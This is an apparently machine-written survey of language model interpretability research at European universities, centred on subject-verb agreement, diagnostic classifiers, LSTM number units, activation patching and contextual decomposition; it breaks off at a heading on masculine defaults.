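# Language model interpretability at European universities: Amsterdam, Edinburgh, EPFL, Copenhagen and their partners

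## The groups, the models and the terms

Interpretability research on language models studies how a neural network gets from the text it receives to the word it predicts. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network predicts well, so whatever it has learned about grammar or meaning is somewhere in those numbers rather than in rules written by a person. From about 2016, computational linguists at European universities developed their own methods of looking for this knowledge, usually starting from a linguistic hypothesis. For example, if a network handles plural subjects correctly, it should represent somewhere whether the subject is singular or plural. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI, in the United States, began a separate effort to reverse-engineer networks into small working parts, or circuits. By about 2023, the two groups were studying the same models.

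### From words to a prediction

The sentence *The keys to the cabinet are on the table* illustrates most of the concepts. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses it to explain subject-verb agreement, the rule that a verb takes the number of its subject. The verb is *are* because the subject, *keys*, is plural. *Cabinet* is singular and closer to the verb, so matching the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly give *is*. A noun like *cabinet*, which comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor.

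A language model assigns each token in its vocabulary, which may be a whole word or a piece of one, a probability of coming next. After *The keys to the cabinet*, the model gets agreement right if it gives *are* a higher probability than *is*. The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) gives a toy example in which *table* is (1, 2.5, 3) and *desk* is close to it at (1.2, 2.5, 2.8), while *dog* is far from both at (2.1, −3, 4). Training also sets the numbers in a model's vectors.

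A recurrent network reads from left to right and keeps a single vector, the hidden state, which it updates at each word:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of the current word and $f$ is a function with learned weights. After *keys* the hidden state is $h_2$. After *cabinet* it is $h_5$ and the network no longer has access to $h_2$, so the information that the subject is plural must survive three updates to reach the verb. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard recurrent model of those years, has gates that regulate how much each new word changes the hidden state. In principle, the gates make it easier to retain information from many words earlier.

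A transformer does without this bottleneck. It keeps a vector for every token and revises all of them layer by layer, so that "hidden state" here means the vector for one token at one layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a running sum. The vector for *cabinet* goes in at the bottom, and each layer adds two things to it:

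$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x), \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The running sum at one token position is called the residual stream. The layer's attention heads make the first addition to it. An attention head at *cabinet* compares the vector there with the vectors at every position up to that point, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and copies in information from each position in proportion to its weight. A head could copy the plural from *keys* in one step, however many words lie between. In models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, heads can also use later words. A feed-forward block makes the second addition. It works on one position at a time, and its individual units are called "neurons".

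At the top sits the unembedding, a matrix with one column for every vocabulary item. Multiplying the final vector at *cabinet* by the column for *are* gives a score, the logit of *are*, and a standard function (softmax) turns all the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum as well:

$$\text{logit}(\textit{are}) = \sum_c f^c \cdot u_{\textit{are}}$$

where $f^c$ is what component $c$ added at this position and $u_{\textit{are}}$ is the column for *are*. Real models also rescale the vector before this step, and analysts usually treat the scale as fixed. If one subtracts the same sum for *is*, every head and every block gets a number for how far it pushes directly towards the plural. It may also have an indirect effect, through later components that read what it wrote, and this calculation misses that.

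### Ways of looking inside

The oldest of the tools is the probe, a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from hidden states. To look for the subject's grammatical number, the researcher collects the hidden states at *cabinet* and at similar points in thousands of sentences, labels each by whether the subject is singular or plural, trains a simple classifier on them and tests it on new sentences. Amsterdam researchers call this a "diagnostic classifier"; other groups used the terms "probing", "decoding" or "auxiliary tasks".

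High probe accuracy shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Linzen and Baroni give an example from McCoy and colleagues (2018), who trained networks to turn statements into questions. This requires moving the main clause's auxiliary, which isn't always the first auxiliary in the sentence. Their probes recovered both auxiliaries with high accuracy, regardless of which one the network's behaviour depended on.

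Attribution means dividing the credit for an output among inputs or components. For example, one can delete *keys* and measure how much the probability of *are* drops, or use the gradient to compute how sensitive the output is to each word. A narrower term, context mixing, refers to how much each token's hidden state draws on each other token at a given layer. Attention weights are an incomplete measure of context mixing because, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, they leave out the size of the vectors that the head multiplies by them, and a very short vector contributes almost nothing even when its weight is large.

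Activation patching tests what an internal vector does by replacing it while the model runs. The researcher runs the model on *The key to the cabinet* and records one vector, such as the output of one head. The researcher then runs the model on *The keys to the cabinet*, substitutes the recorded vector for the new one, and lets the computation continue. If the preference for *are* over *is* shrinks or flips, the vector carried information about grammatical number that the model used. Some researchers substitute zeros or random noise instead, which is simpler but can push the model into states it never enters on real text. Later components also sometimes compensate for the replacement, so an important head can appear to have no effect.

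A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. They usually test this by measuring circuit faithfulness, which is how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is disabled or corrupted. This is easy to confuse with explanation faithfulness, which is how well an explanation given to a person, such as a set of highlighted words, reflects the computation that produced the prediction, regardless of how persuasive the explanation is.

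Two later tools are the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder. The logit lens applies the unembedding to a hidden state from a middle layer, to see which words already score highly. In a multilingual model, the language that the middle-layer states appear to be in is called the latent language, and it may differ from the languages of both the prompt and the answer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, or "features", from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature responds to one kind of thing, whereas single neurons often respond to several unrelated ones.

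### Why agreement came first

Linguists chose English verb endings as a first test of language models because of an argument that was by then almost thirty years old. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, argued that thought has combinatorial structure, and that this explains why related abilities occur together, so that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They concluded that the mind is not a neural network at the level that matters for cognition, though networks might be the hardware that runs a symbolic system. Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied from Edinburgh, in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, that the argument assumed network researchers had no use for structured representations, when many of them had been trying to build them.

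By 2016, networks trained on ordinary text had become good enough to test, and subject-verb agreement suited the purpose well. A verb agrees with its subject, which is determined by the structure of the sentence rather than by word order alone. Test items were also easy to collect, since any sentence with a present-tense verb provides one. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, who worked in Paris and at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, took about 1.35 million of them from Wikipedia and trained a small LSTM, with 50 hidden units, to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural.

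The LSTM trained directly on the task erred in 0.83% of cases, but most sentences are easy, and a version that received only the common nouns erred in just 4.2%. Sentences with attractors are more informative. On these, the full network's error rate rose slowly, reaching 17.6% with four attractors in a row, where the nouns-only networks did worse than chance. So the LSTM had learned something about structure from direct training. A network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hard cases, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone was not enough.

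About two years later, Gulordava and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion. Their study, which Linzen and Baroni review, found that LSTMs trained only on word prediction had high agreement accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced the content words to produce grammatical nonsense. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that Goldberg tested BERT in 2019 and found it near-perfect on the 2016 task, with no noticeable drop in accuracy on sentences with several attractors.

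These results don't settle the older dispute. Linzen and Baroni argue that a network is not a blank slate, because its architecture favours some generalisations over others, and they note that BERT was trained on 4 billion words, while a child hears at most 10 million a year. But the results did change the question worth asking. It is now whether a network that gets agreement right uses something like a grammatical rule or a set of shortcuts, and researchers often can't tell which from its behaviour alone.

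### Who worked where

Most of the work came from eight universities, and the people in them moved about and wrote papers together.

| University | Researchers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Willem Zuidema, Dieuwke Hupkes, Ivan Titov, Sandro Pezzelle | Probes, agreement, circuits |
| Edinburgh | Ivan Titov, Elena Voita | Measuring probes, masking components |
| Tilburg | Afra Alishahi, Grzegorz Chrupała, Hosein Mohebbi | Context mixing, speech models |
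| Groningen | Arianna Bisazza, Gabriele Sarti | Attribution, machine translation |
| Polytechnic University of Catalonia (UPC), Barcelona | Javier Ferrando, Marta R. Costa-jussà | Context mixing, information flow |
| EPFL, Lausanne | Robert West, Antoine Bosselut | Multilingual models |
| ETH Zurich | Ryan Cotterell | Information theory of probes |
| Copenhagen | Isabelle Augenstein, Pepa Atanasova | Faithfulness of explanations |

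Titov belongs in two rows because the InDeep *Events* page still listed him under both Amsterdam and Edinburgh in December 2025. Costa-jussà had left Barcelona for FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, by the time her primer with Ferrando, Sarti and Bisazza came out in May 2024.

The BlackboxNLP workshop gave these groups a common meeting place. Alishahi and Chrupała in Tilburg, together with Linzen, by then at Johns Hopkins University, organised the first one in October 2018 as part of a large conference on natural language processing (NLP). It drew 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up, according to *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019). The best paper award went to an Amsterdam study of agreement. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) traces the workshop's subject back to before the revival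 of deep learning, but before the workshop, researchers working on it had often struggled to find an audience.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) soon recognised the field formally by creating a track for "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP" at its 2020 meeting, which the programme chairs announced in *The First Call for Papers is Out!* (ACL 2020). Reviewers accepted 29 of the track's 95 submissions, or 30.5%, compared with 22.7% for the conference as a whole, according to ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* (2020). The track was still small compared with machine translation, which had 245 submissions.

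In the Netherlands the work also had its own budget through InDeep, a consortium led by Zuidema that joined Amsterdam, Tilburg and Groningen with Radboud University in Nijmegen and the Free University in Amsterdam. The Dutch research council NWO gave it 2 million euros for the five years from mid-2021 to mid-2026, and partners such as the telecoms company KPN and the music service Chordify contributed in kind. This support explains why the project was broader than the papers on grammar suggest. It covered speech and music as well as text, and its members promised tools that companies could try out. In December 2025, Sarti became the first of the project's doctoral candidates to finish. Papers from the wider circle of researchers acknowledge two European Research Council grants, BroadSem (Titov's) and ExplainYourself (Augenstein's), and the Swiss National Science Foundation.

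By March 2024, the teaching had caught up with developments in America. InDeep's *Tutorials* (2024) page lists a three-hour tutorial in Malta, taught by Mohebbi, Alishahi, Zuidema and others, with one lecture on context mixing and another on circuits.

### The word "mechanistic"

Chris Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles on image recognition that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. Most interpretability work on images at the time consisted of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter for a decision, and Olah wanted a name that distinguished the study of circuits from them. Several of the researchers then moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language models. Linguists had already been studying the internal workings of language networks for years, and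 there was some friction between the two groups before they began to work together.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses that the word has since acquired:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network, linking input to output through intermediate states. Activation patching qualifies; a probe by itself does not.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, probes included.
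- **Narrow cultural:** research by people who came to the field through the circuits community, many of them out of concern about the dangers of advanced AI.
- **Broad cultural:** all interpretability research on AI, and on language models in particular.

The cultural senses sort papers by their authors, which Saphra and Wiegreffe argue matches how people use the label. Two papers with the same method can therefore be classified differently. The Amsterdam study that won the prize in 2018 read the subject's number from an LSTM's hidden states, then changed those states and found that the network's choice of verb changed too. That intervention is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, and it came two years before Olah's phrase appeared in print.

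## Diagnostic classifiers in Amsterdam

The agreement study that won the 2018 workshop prize used a method that two of its authors had first developed on arithmetic. *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) investigates how a network that reads one word at a time handles phrases inside phrases. It starts with arithmetic because it is easy to write down exactly what a network should have worked out halfway through a sum, which nobody can do for an ordinary sentence.

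### A language of sums

The artificial language has words for the whole numbers from −10 to 10, for plus and minus, and for the two brackets. The meaning of an expression is simply its answer, so (10 − (5 + 3)) means 2. Hupkes and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read such expressions symbol by symbol and give the answer at the end. A GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM, and these were tiny, with a hidden state of 15 numbers. At each symbol the network computes a candidate for its new state, $\tilde{h}_t$, and blends it with the old state:

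$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The gate $z_t$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each of the 15 units, and a unit whose gate stays near 1 keeps its old value. The training data contained expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers, 3,000 of each. Most of the 20 networks also generalised to lengths that were not in the training data. Their errors grew slowly as expressions lengthened to nine numbers, or 33 symbols including operators and brackets.

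The researchers then wrote down two procedures that would solve the task. The recursive strategy works out the innermost bracket first and keeps the unfinished outer results on a stack. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. For (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), they hold these values:

| Symbol just read | Recursive | Cumulative |
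|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| final bracket | −1 | −1 |

After the 3, the recursive strategy holds −1, the value of (2 − 3). The cumulative strategy has already subtracted 2 from 5, and it now adds the 3 to get 6, because the 3 follows a minus inside a bracket that also follows a minus. The recursive strategy has to keep the 5 in memory until the outer bracket closes, whereas the cumulative strategy only needs to keep track of which signs apply.

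Plots of the 15 units gave some hints. Two units, for example, changed sharply whenever the running total switched from adding to subtracting. But a plot can't show whether the network computes that switch, and it misses anything spread over several units. So Hupkes and colleagues trained a diagnostic classifier for each strategy. They ran the finished GRU on many expressions, paired each hidden state with the value that the strategy would hold at that point, and fitted a linear model:

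$$\hat{y}_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

The GRU's weights stayed fixed. The diagnostic classifier was linear because a more powerful one might do the arithmetic itself, and its success would reveal little about the GRU.

On 5,000 nine-number expressions, the values predicted from the hidden states correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative strategy's values and at 0.52 with the recursive strategy's. A separate classifier recovered whether the running total was in adding or subtracting mode, with 98 to 100% accuracy on expressions of up to five numbers and 93% on expressions of nine. The two strategies' values overlap because both start from the first number and end at the same answer, so the 0.52 correlation doesn't mean that the network was half recursive.

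The cumulative strategy doesn't fit perfectly either. In a right-branching expression such as (5 − (2 − (3 + 7))), all the brackets close at the end, so the strategy never has to restore an earlier sign. These expressions should therefore be easier than left-branching ones such as (((5 − 2) − 3) + 7), which do require the stack of signs. But the classifiers did very well on left-branching expressions and poorly on right-branching ones, and the GRUs also found the right-branching ones much harder. The decoded totals changed gradually from symbol to symbol, while the real totals stay constant and then jump. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy.

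They took high classifier accuracy as a sign that the network computes the quantity. This was an inference, since they never altered a hidden state to see whether the answer changed. It was better supported here than in most later uses of probes, because everything a GRU retains has to pass through its one hidden state, and the output layer that produces the answer is also a linear function of that state.

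### Grammatical number in a language model

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) extended the method to a real language model. They used a two-layer English LSTM, with 650 units per layer, that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. Each layer has a hidden state, a memory cell and three gates, which makes ten sets of activations in all. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each set to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural, using 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb.

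The researchers tested the classifiers separately on sentences where the LSTM preferred the right verb and sentences where it preferred the wrong one. From the second layer's memory cell, the classifier recovered the number with 91% accuracy when the LSTM was right and 65% when it was wrong. From the first layer's memory cell, its accuracy was 76% and 58%. The information was therefore clearest in the second layer, and clearer when the LSTM preferred the right verb.

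To find out when errors arose, they used a technique from cognitive neuroscience, training a separate classifier for each word position and testing it at every other position. The test sentences had an attractor three words after the subject. Classifiers trained at the subject or the verb worked badly elsewhere, while those trained on the words in between worked well on one another's positions. The LSTM appears to encode number in one form at the subject and then in another, more stable form until the verb, so a classifier trained only at the subject would have missed most of what the network retained.

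In successful sentences, accuracy dipped only slightly at the attractor, but in failed ones it fell below chance on the next two words. A classifier with no information would score about 50%, so a lower score means the states resembled those of a subject with the opposite number, which is the attractor's number. Giulianelli and colleagues instead describe the information as disappearing. The failed sentences also had lower accuracy at the subject itself and at the word after it, before any attractor had appeared, so the subject's number was poorly encoded from the start.

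This suggested where to intervene. The researchers let the LSTM read as far as the subject, paused it and applied classifiers to the hidden state and memory cell of both layers. They then moved each vector a small step in the direction that reduced its classifier's error $L$ with respect to the correct number:

$$h' = h - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}, \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

The LSTM processed the rest of the sentence without further adjustment. After *An official estimate issued in 2003*, the original model scored *suggest* slightly higher than *suggests*, at −5.70 against −5.75. With the adjustment, *suggests* scored −5.69 and *suggest* fell to −6.44, so nearly all of the change came from a lower score for the wrong form.

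Over the whole test, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense. The test set has 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, so the gains amount to only 3 more correct answers out of 41 and 18 more out of 369. Most of the errors remained, even though the intervention had supplied the correct grammatical number.

Still, the nudge changed more than the classifier's output. Its effect lasted to the end of the sentence and reached gates that the researchers hadn't touched, and they found little disturbance to ordinary word prediction. The direction that the classifier had learned must therefore overlap with something the LSTM uses to predict verbs. Giulianelli and colleagues don't report the natural companion test of pushing towards the wrong number, which ought to make agreement worse.

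### Two number units and a syntax unit

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied the same LSTM one unit at a time. Hupkes co-wrote the paper with researchers from Facebook and a neuroscience centre near Paris. The team regarded diagnostic classifiers as only indirect evidence of how a network works. They mainly used ablation, setting each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measuring agreement on template sentences, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

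Units 776 and 988 stood out. The table gives agreement accuracy in per cent, and a dash marks a drop of less than 10%.

| Sentences | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The boys near the car greet* | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| *The boy near the cars greets* | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. The templates were essential for finding the singular unit, because the mixed Wikipedia sentences would not have revealed it.

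The gates explain how a single unit can carry a number past an attractor. Each LSTM unit updates its memory $C$ and its output $h$ as follows:

$$C_t = f_t \, C_{t-1} + i_t \, \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

The forget gate $f$ controls how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $i$ controls how much of the new candidate $\tilde{C}$ is added, and the output gate $o$ controls how much of the memory is output. In *The boy near the cars greets*, unit 988 clears its memory at *boy*, opens its input gate and stores a strongly negative value, which stands for "singular". Over the next words, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so *cars* can't overwrite the value. The output gate opens just before the verb. The unit's outgoing weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so multiplying them by the stored value gives a positive result, which raises the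 scores of those forms. Unit 776 does the same for plurals.

The input gate closes one word later than this account requires. Lakretz and colleagues tentatively suggest that the delay helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the grammatical number.

To find what sets these gates, the researchers did use a probe. They trained a linear model to predict, from all the units together, how many phrases were still open at each word. A small group of units had unusually large weights in this model. One of them, unit 1150, rose in activity from the subject to the verb and then dropped sharply, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. Its weights to the two number units' forget gates were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming connection, and its weights to their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 below it. So while unit 1150 is active, it pushes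 both number units to retain their stored information and limit input from new nouns.

The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for units 776 and 988. Removing the whole group of syntax units damaged agreement across an intervening noun in most conditions, compared with removing random groups of the same size. But when units were removed one at a time, including 1150, only removing 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy to around chance. The evidence that unit 1150 acts as a controller therefore comes mainly from its activity and its connections.

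Lakretz and colleagues called this arrangement a "neural circuit" a year before OpenAI's Circuits thread began. Much as later researchers did with transformers, they named a few components, described each one's job and the connections between them, and tested the claim with ablations. They did not test the circuit's faithfulness by running the three units with everything else disabled. The three would probably not have been enough. Ten other units also encode number, but they switch to the number of the most recent noun. Removing those ten hurt performance on the easy sentences, in which the verb closely follows the subject.

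Lakretz and colleagues also noticed that the two long-range units almost always held the right number, even when the LSTM chose the wrong verb. They suspected interference from the short-range units. If so, a classifier that reads a whole layer could have picked up the attractor's number from the short-range units in the earlier study's failed sentences, while units 776 and 988 still held the subject's number. Neither team checked this on the other's sentences.

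### From "decodable" to "used"

A successful probe shows only that information is decodable. If changing that information, and as little else as possible, changes the output accordingly, the network uses it. When a network makes a wrong prediction, information can be decodable but unused. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) reports an example from Basque, in which an LSTM learned to restore missing suffixes. Even when the LSTM chose the wrong suffix, classifiers could largely recover the information needed for the right one. However, these classifiers had two hidden layers, so they may have done some of the computation that the LSTM failed to do.

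A recent arithmetic experiment separates the two more cleanly. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given the number $N$, the base $B$ and the position $D$, the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

so that 255 in base 16 has the digit 15 at position 1. The formula suggests steps, much as the bracketed sums did: compute $B^D$, divide, round down, take the remainder. The transformers were right 99.83% of the time on new combinations of number and base. At the token for $D$, linear probes recovered the quotient $N/B^D$ almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning that they accounted for 96% of its variance. By the reasoning of 2017, the network was dividing.

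Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from that token with what they would have read in another problem. If the token supplied a quotient, changing $N$ or $B$ in the other problem should have changed the answer, but it never did. When only $D$ differed, the answer switched to that of the other problem 99.84% of the time. The answer positions therefore took only $D$ from the token, even though the quotient was plainly decodable there. Part of the explanation is that the quotient was already substantially decodable from untrained networks with random weights. The conclusion covers only this route through the model, but a search for a sparse circuit also found that the model kept $N$, $B$ and $D$ mostly separate and combined them late.

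This doesn't refute the GRU result, since a GRU has only one state, whereas later positions in a transformer need not use much of what any one vector contains. But a correlation of 0.95 is not enough on its own to settle the question, and the same caution applies to bracketed arithmetic in large language models. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.2-3B arithmetic problems with three numbers and kept the 4,401 that it solved. A linear probe recovered the intermediate result well from just after the first layer, but the logit lens showed that result as the top word in only 63.6% of cases, and only from layer 16 onwards.

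The early probe result may be due largely to the probe itself. If two factors vary evenly between 1 and 9, a linear function of the factors accounts for 88% of the variance in their product, so a probe can score well in a layer that has gathered the operands but not multiplied them. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also swapped parts of the hidden states of the plus and times signs, which sometimes made the model calculate in the wrong order. This is better evidence that the model uses the information, although they give only examples and no success rate. The simplest probes also don't always work in language models. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), plain linear probes did poorly on intermediate results in word problems, while logistic, circular and small neural-network probes reached 80 to 90% in the best layers.

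### Agreement in current transformers

Researchers still train probes for grammatical number. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies one to Linzen and colleagues' sentences at successive stages of a transformer's training, and uses a control probe to help interpret the score. But most of the new evidence about whether models use the information that probes find comes from interventions.

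Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, cite both the Giulianelli and the Lakretz study as early work on the mechanisms of agreement, and they supply a test that Lakretz and colleagues lacked. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. Let $G_b$ be the model's average preference for *is* over *are*, as a log ratio, after phrases like *The key to the cabinet*, and $G_s$ the same preference after *The keys to the cabinet*. For any set of components they computed

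$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{avg}}}{G_b}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{swap}}}{G_b - G_s}$$

$G_{\text{avg}}$ is the preference that remains when the components' activations are set to their average values, and $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the preference when the activations come from the plural sentence. Ablating single units, as in 2019, corresponds to the first measure. The second tests whether the components alone can switch the model's preference to the plural verb while the rest of the model processes a singular subject.

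By these measures, 18 neurons and one attention head form the main circuit for agreement in the fully trained Pythia-1b, which has a billion parameters. The head passes on grammatical number along a single direction. The same components also worked on other sentence types and on text from Wikipedia. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the model already had 99.0% accuracy, but two other heads carried the number and many more neurons took part. The mechanism kept changing for most of training while accuracy stayed high (94.8% at the end), so a circuit found in one saved copy of the model may not describe a later one.

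Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found a single direction for subject-verb agreement in each of six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). Removing this direction damaged agreement and flipping it reversed the preferred verb, including in text the models generated freely. A linear classifier is therefore a reasonable tool for detecting grammatical number, even in models far larger than the 2018 LSTM.

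The direction that a probe learns may still differ from the one that the model uses. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), working at EPFL and in Leiden, tested close variants of the Amsterdam nudge in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*. They pushed the final-layer state of Llama-3-8B along the gradient of a number probe, then used separately trained probes to check whether the subject's number had changed and the number of every other noun had stayed the same. On Wikipedia sentences, two versions of the nudge scored 0.42 and 0.47 out of 1. Their own method, which uses no probe and pushes the state along the difference between the two verbs' columns in the unembedding, scored 0.87. The gap was much smaller on template sentences with a prepositional phrase, where one version of the nudge scored 0.91 and their method scored 0.97. At the final layer, a push along the unembedding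 favours the desired verb by construction, so its success doesn't show where the model represents the subject's number. But the low scores on Wikipedia sentences show that pushing along one probe's gradient may not produce the intended change when other probes are used to measure it.

One detail of the LSTM's mechanism may not apply to transformers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M that represent plural nouns, plural subjects and an upcoming plural verb. Strengthening these features after *the men in the park* leads the model to predict *are*, *do* or *have*, while strengthening the corresponding singular features has less effect. This suggests that the model represents the singular as the absence of a plural mark. The LSTM had one unit for singular and one for plural, though on ordinary Wikipedia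 sentences only removing the plural unit substantially hurt performance.

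## Contextual decomposition and default gender and number

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found that the English LSTM that stores singular and plural in separate units defaults to singular verbs and masculine pronouns. It needs evidence from the sentence mainly when it predicts a plural or a feminine. They used an attribution method adapted from contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, had developed at Berkeley and Google to explain how LSTMs classify reviews as positive or negative.

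### Splitting a hidden state in two

The researcher chooses a word or phrase, and the method splits every hidden state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The part β comes from the chosen words, and γ comes from everything else. The method carries this split through each operation to the output, where the logit of a word such as *are* also splits into a β part and a γ part. The β part is the chosen words' contribution to the logit.

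Multiplying by a matrix causes no difficulty, because $W(\beta + \gamma) = W\beta + W\gamma$. Nonlinear functions do. Suppose a unit receives β = 1 and γ = 0.5 and applies tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The output is tanh(1.5) = 0.905, but tanh(1) and tanh(0.5) add up to 1.224, so the two parts can't both keep the values they would have had alone. Murdoch and colleagues measure how much each part adds when it comes first and how much it adds when it comes second, and take the average:

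$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(1) - \tanh(0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(1.5) - \tanh(0.5)] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.762 + 0.443) \approx 0.602$$

$$\gamma' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(0.5) - \tanh(0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(1.5) - \tanh(1)] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.462 + 0.144) \approx 0.303$$

The two results add up to 0.905 again. With three or four inputs, the method averages over every possible order. Game theorists use the same rule, the Shapley value, to divide a joint payoff among players.

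An LSTM's gates also multiply two quantities together. If each is the sum of a β part and a γ part, the product contains mixed terms that could go to either part. Murdoch and colleagues assigned every mixed term to γ, so that β held only what the phrase contributed by itself. This worked well on reviews. In *used to be my favorite*, their method scored *my favorite* as strongly positive and *used to be* as strongly negative, while the four older methods they compared it with rated *favorite* as neutral or negative because the whole phrase is negative.

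### What the Amsterdam version counts

For agreement, that strict rule discards too much. Suppose a memory cell holds the value 2, all of it from the subject, and the forget gate is at 0.9, so the cell keeps 1.8. Of the gate's value, 0.3 comes from the subject and the network's constants, and 0.6 comes from later words. The original rule attributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to the subject and moves the other 1.2 to γ, even though the stored information is still about the subject.

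Jumelet and colleagues attribute all 1.8 to the subject. They argue that the subject determines the form of the verb, while the words in between help determine when the model should use that information. Their generalised version therefore keeps information from the phrase in β when other words control the gate. When the phrase opens a gate for information from elsewhere, the result still goes to γ.

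The generalised version also lets researchers choose which interactions count, so they can use the same sentence to answer different questions. Updating the memory cell produces 15 products of this kind, and the original rule puts five of them in β. Jumelet and colleagues defined one set for the subject's contribution, another for the subject without the network's bias terms, and a third for the bias terms alone. A bias term is a constant, set during training, that the network adds regardless of the input. Jumelet and colleagues call these constants "intercepts" to avoid confusion with social bias.

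### Singular by default

They applied this to the Wikipedia LSTM and the template sentences from the study of number units, such as *The boys near the car greet*. The table shows how often, in per cent, the right verb form scored higher.

| Subject, attractor | Full model | Subject only | Bias terms only | Subject without bias interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
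| singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

When the subject is plural, its own contribution is enough to choose the correct verb, and discarding the other contributions removes the attractor's interference. When both nouns are singular, discarding the other contributions lowers accuracy, so the full model must get some of its preference for the singular verb from outside the subject. One source is the bias terms, shown in the third column. On their own, they favour the singular verb in almost every sentence, so they are nearly always right when the subject is singular and wrong when it is plural.

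The singular default comes from the biases inside the LSTM's gates, not from how often the verb forms occur. The plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text as the singular ones, partly because an English plural verb looks the same as the infinitive. The constants that the model adds to each word's logit at the end reflect this difference, and on average they favour plural verbs.

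A singular subject does provide the LSTM with evidence for a singular verb, but less consistently than a plural subject does for a plural verb. The last column still includes the final constants that favour plural verbs. When Jumelet and colleagues removed those too, the singular subject alone favoured the right verb in 88.7% of sentences with a singular attractor and 83.5% of those with a plural one.

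### Masculine by default

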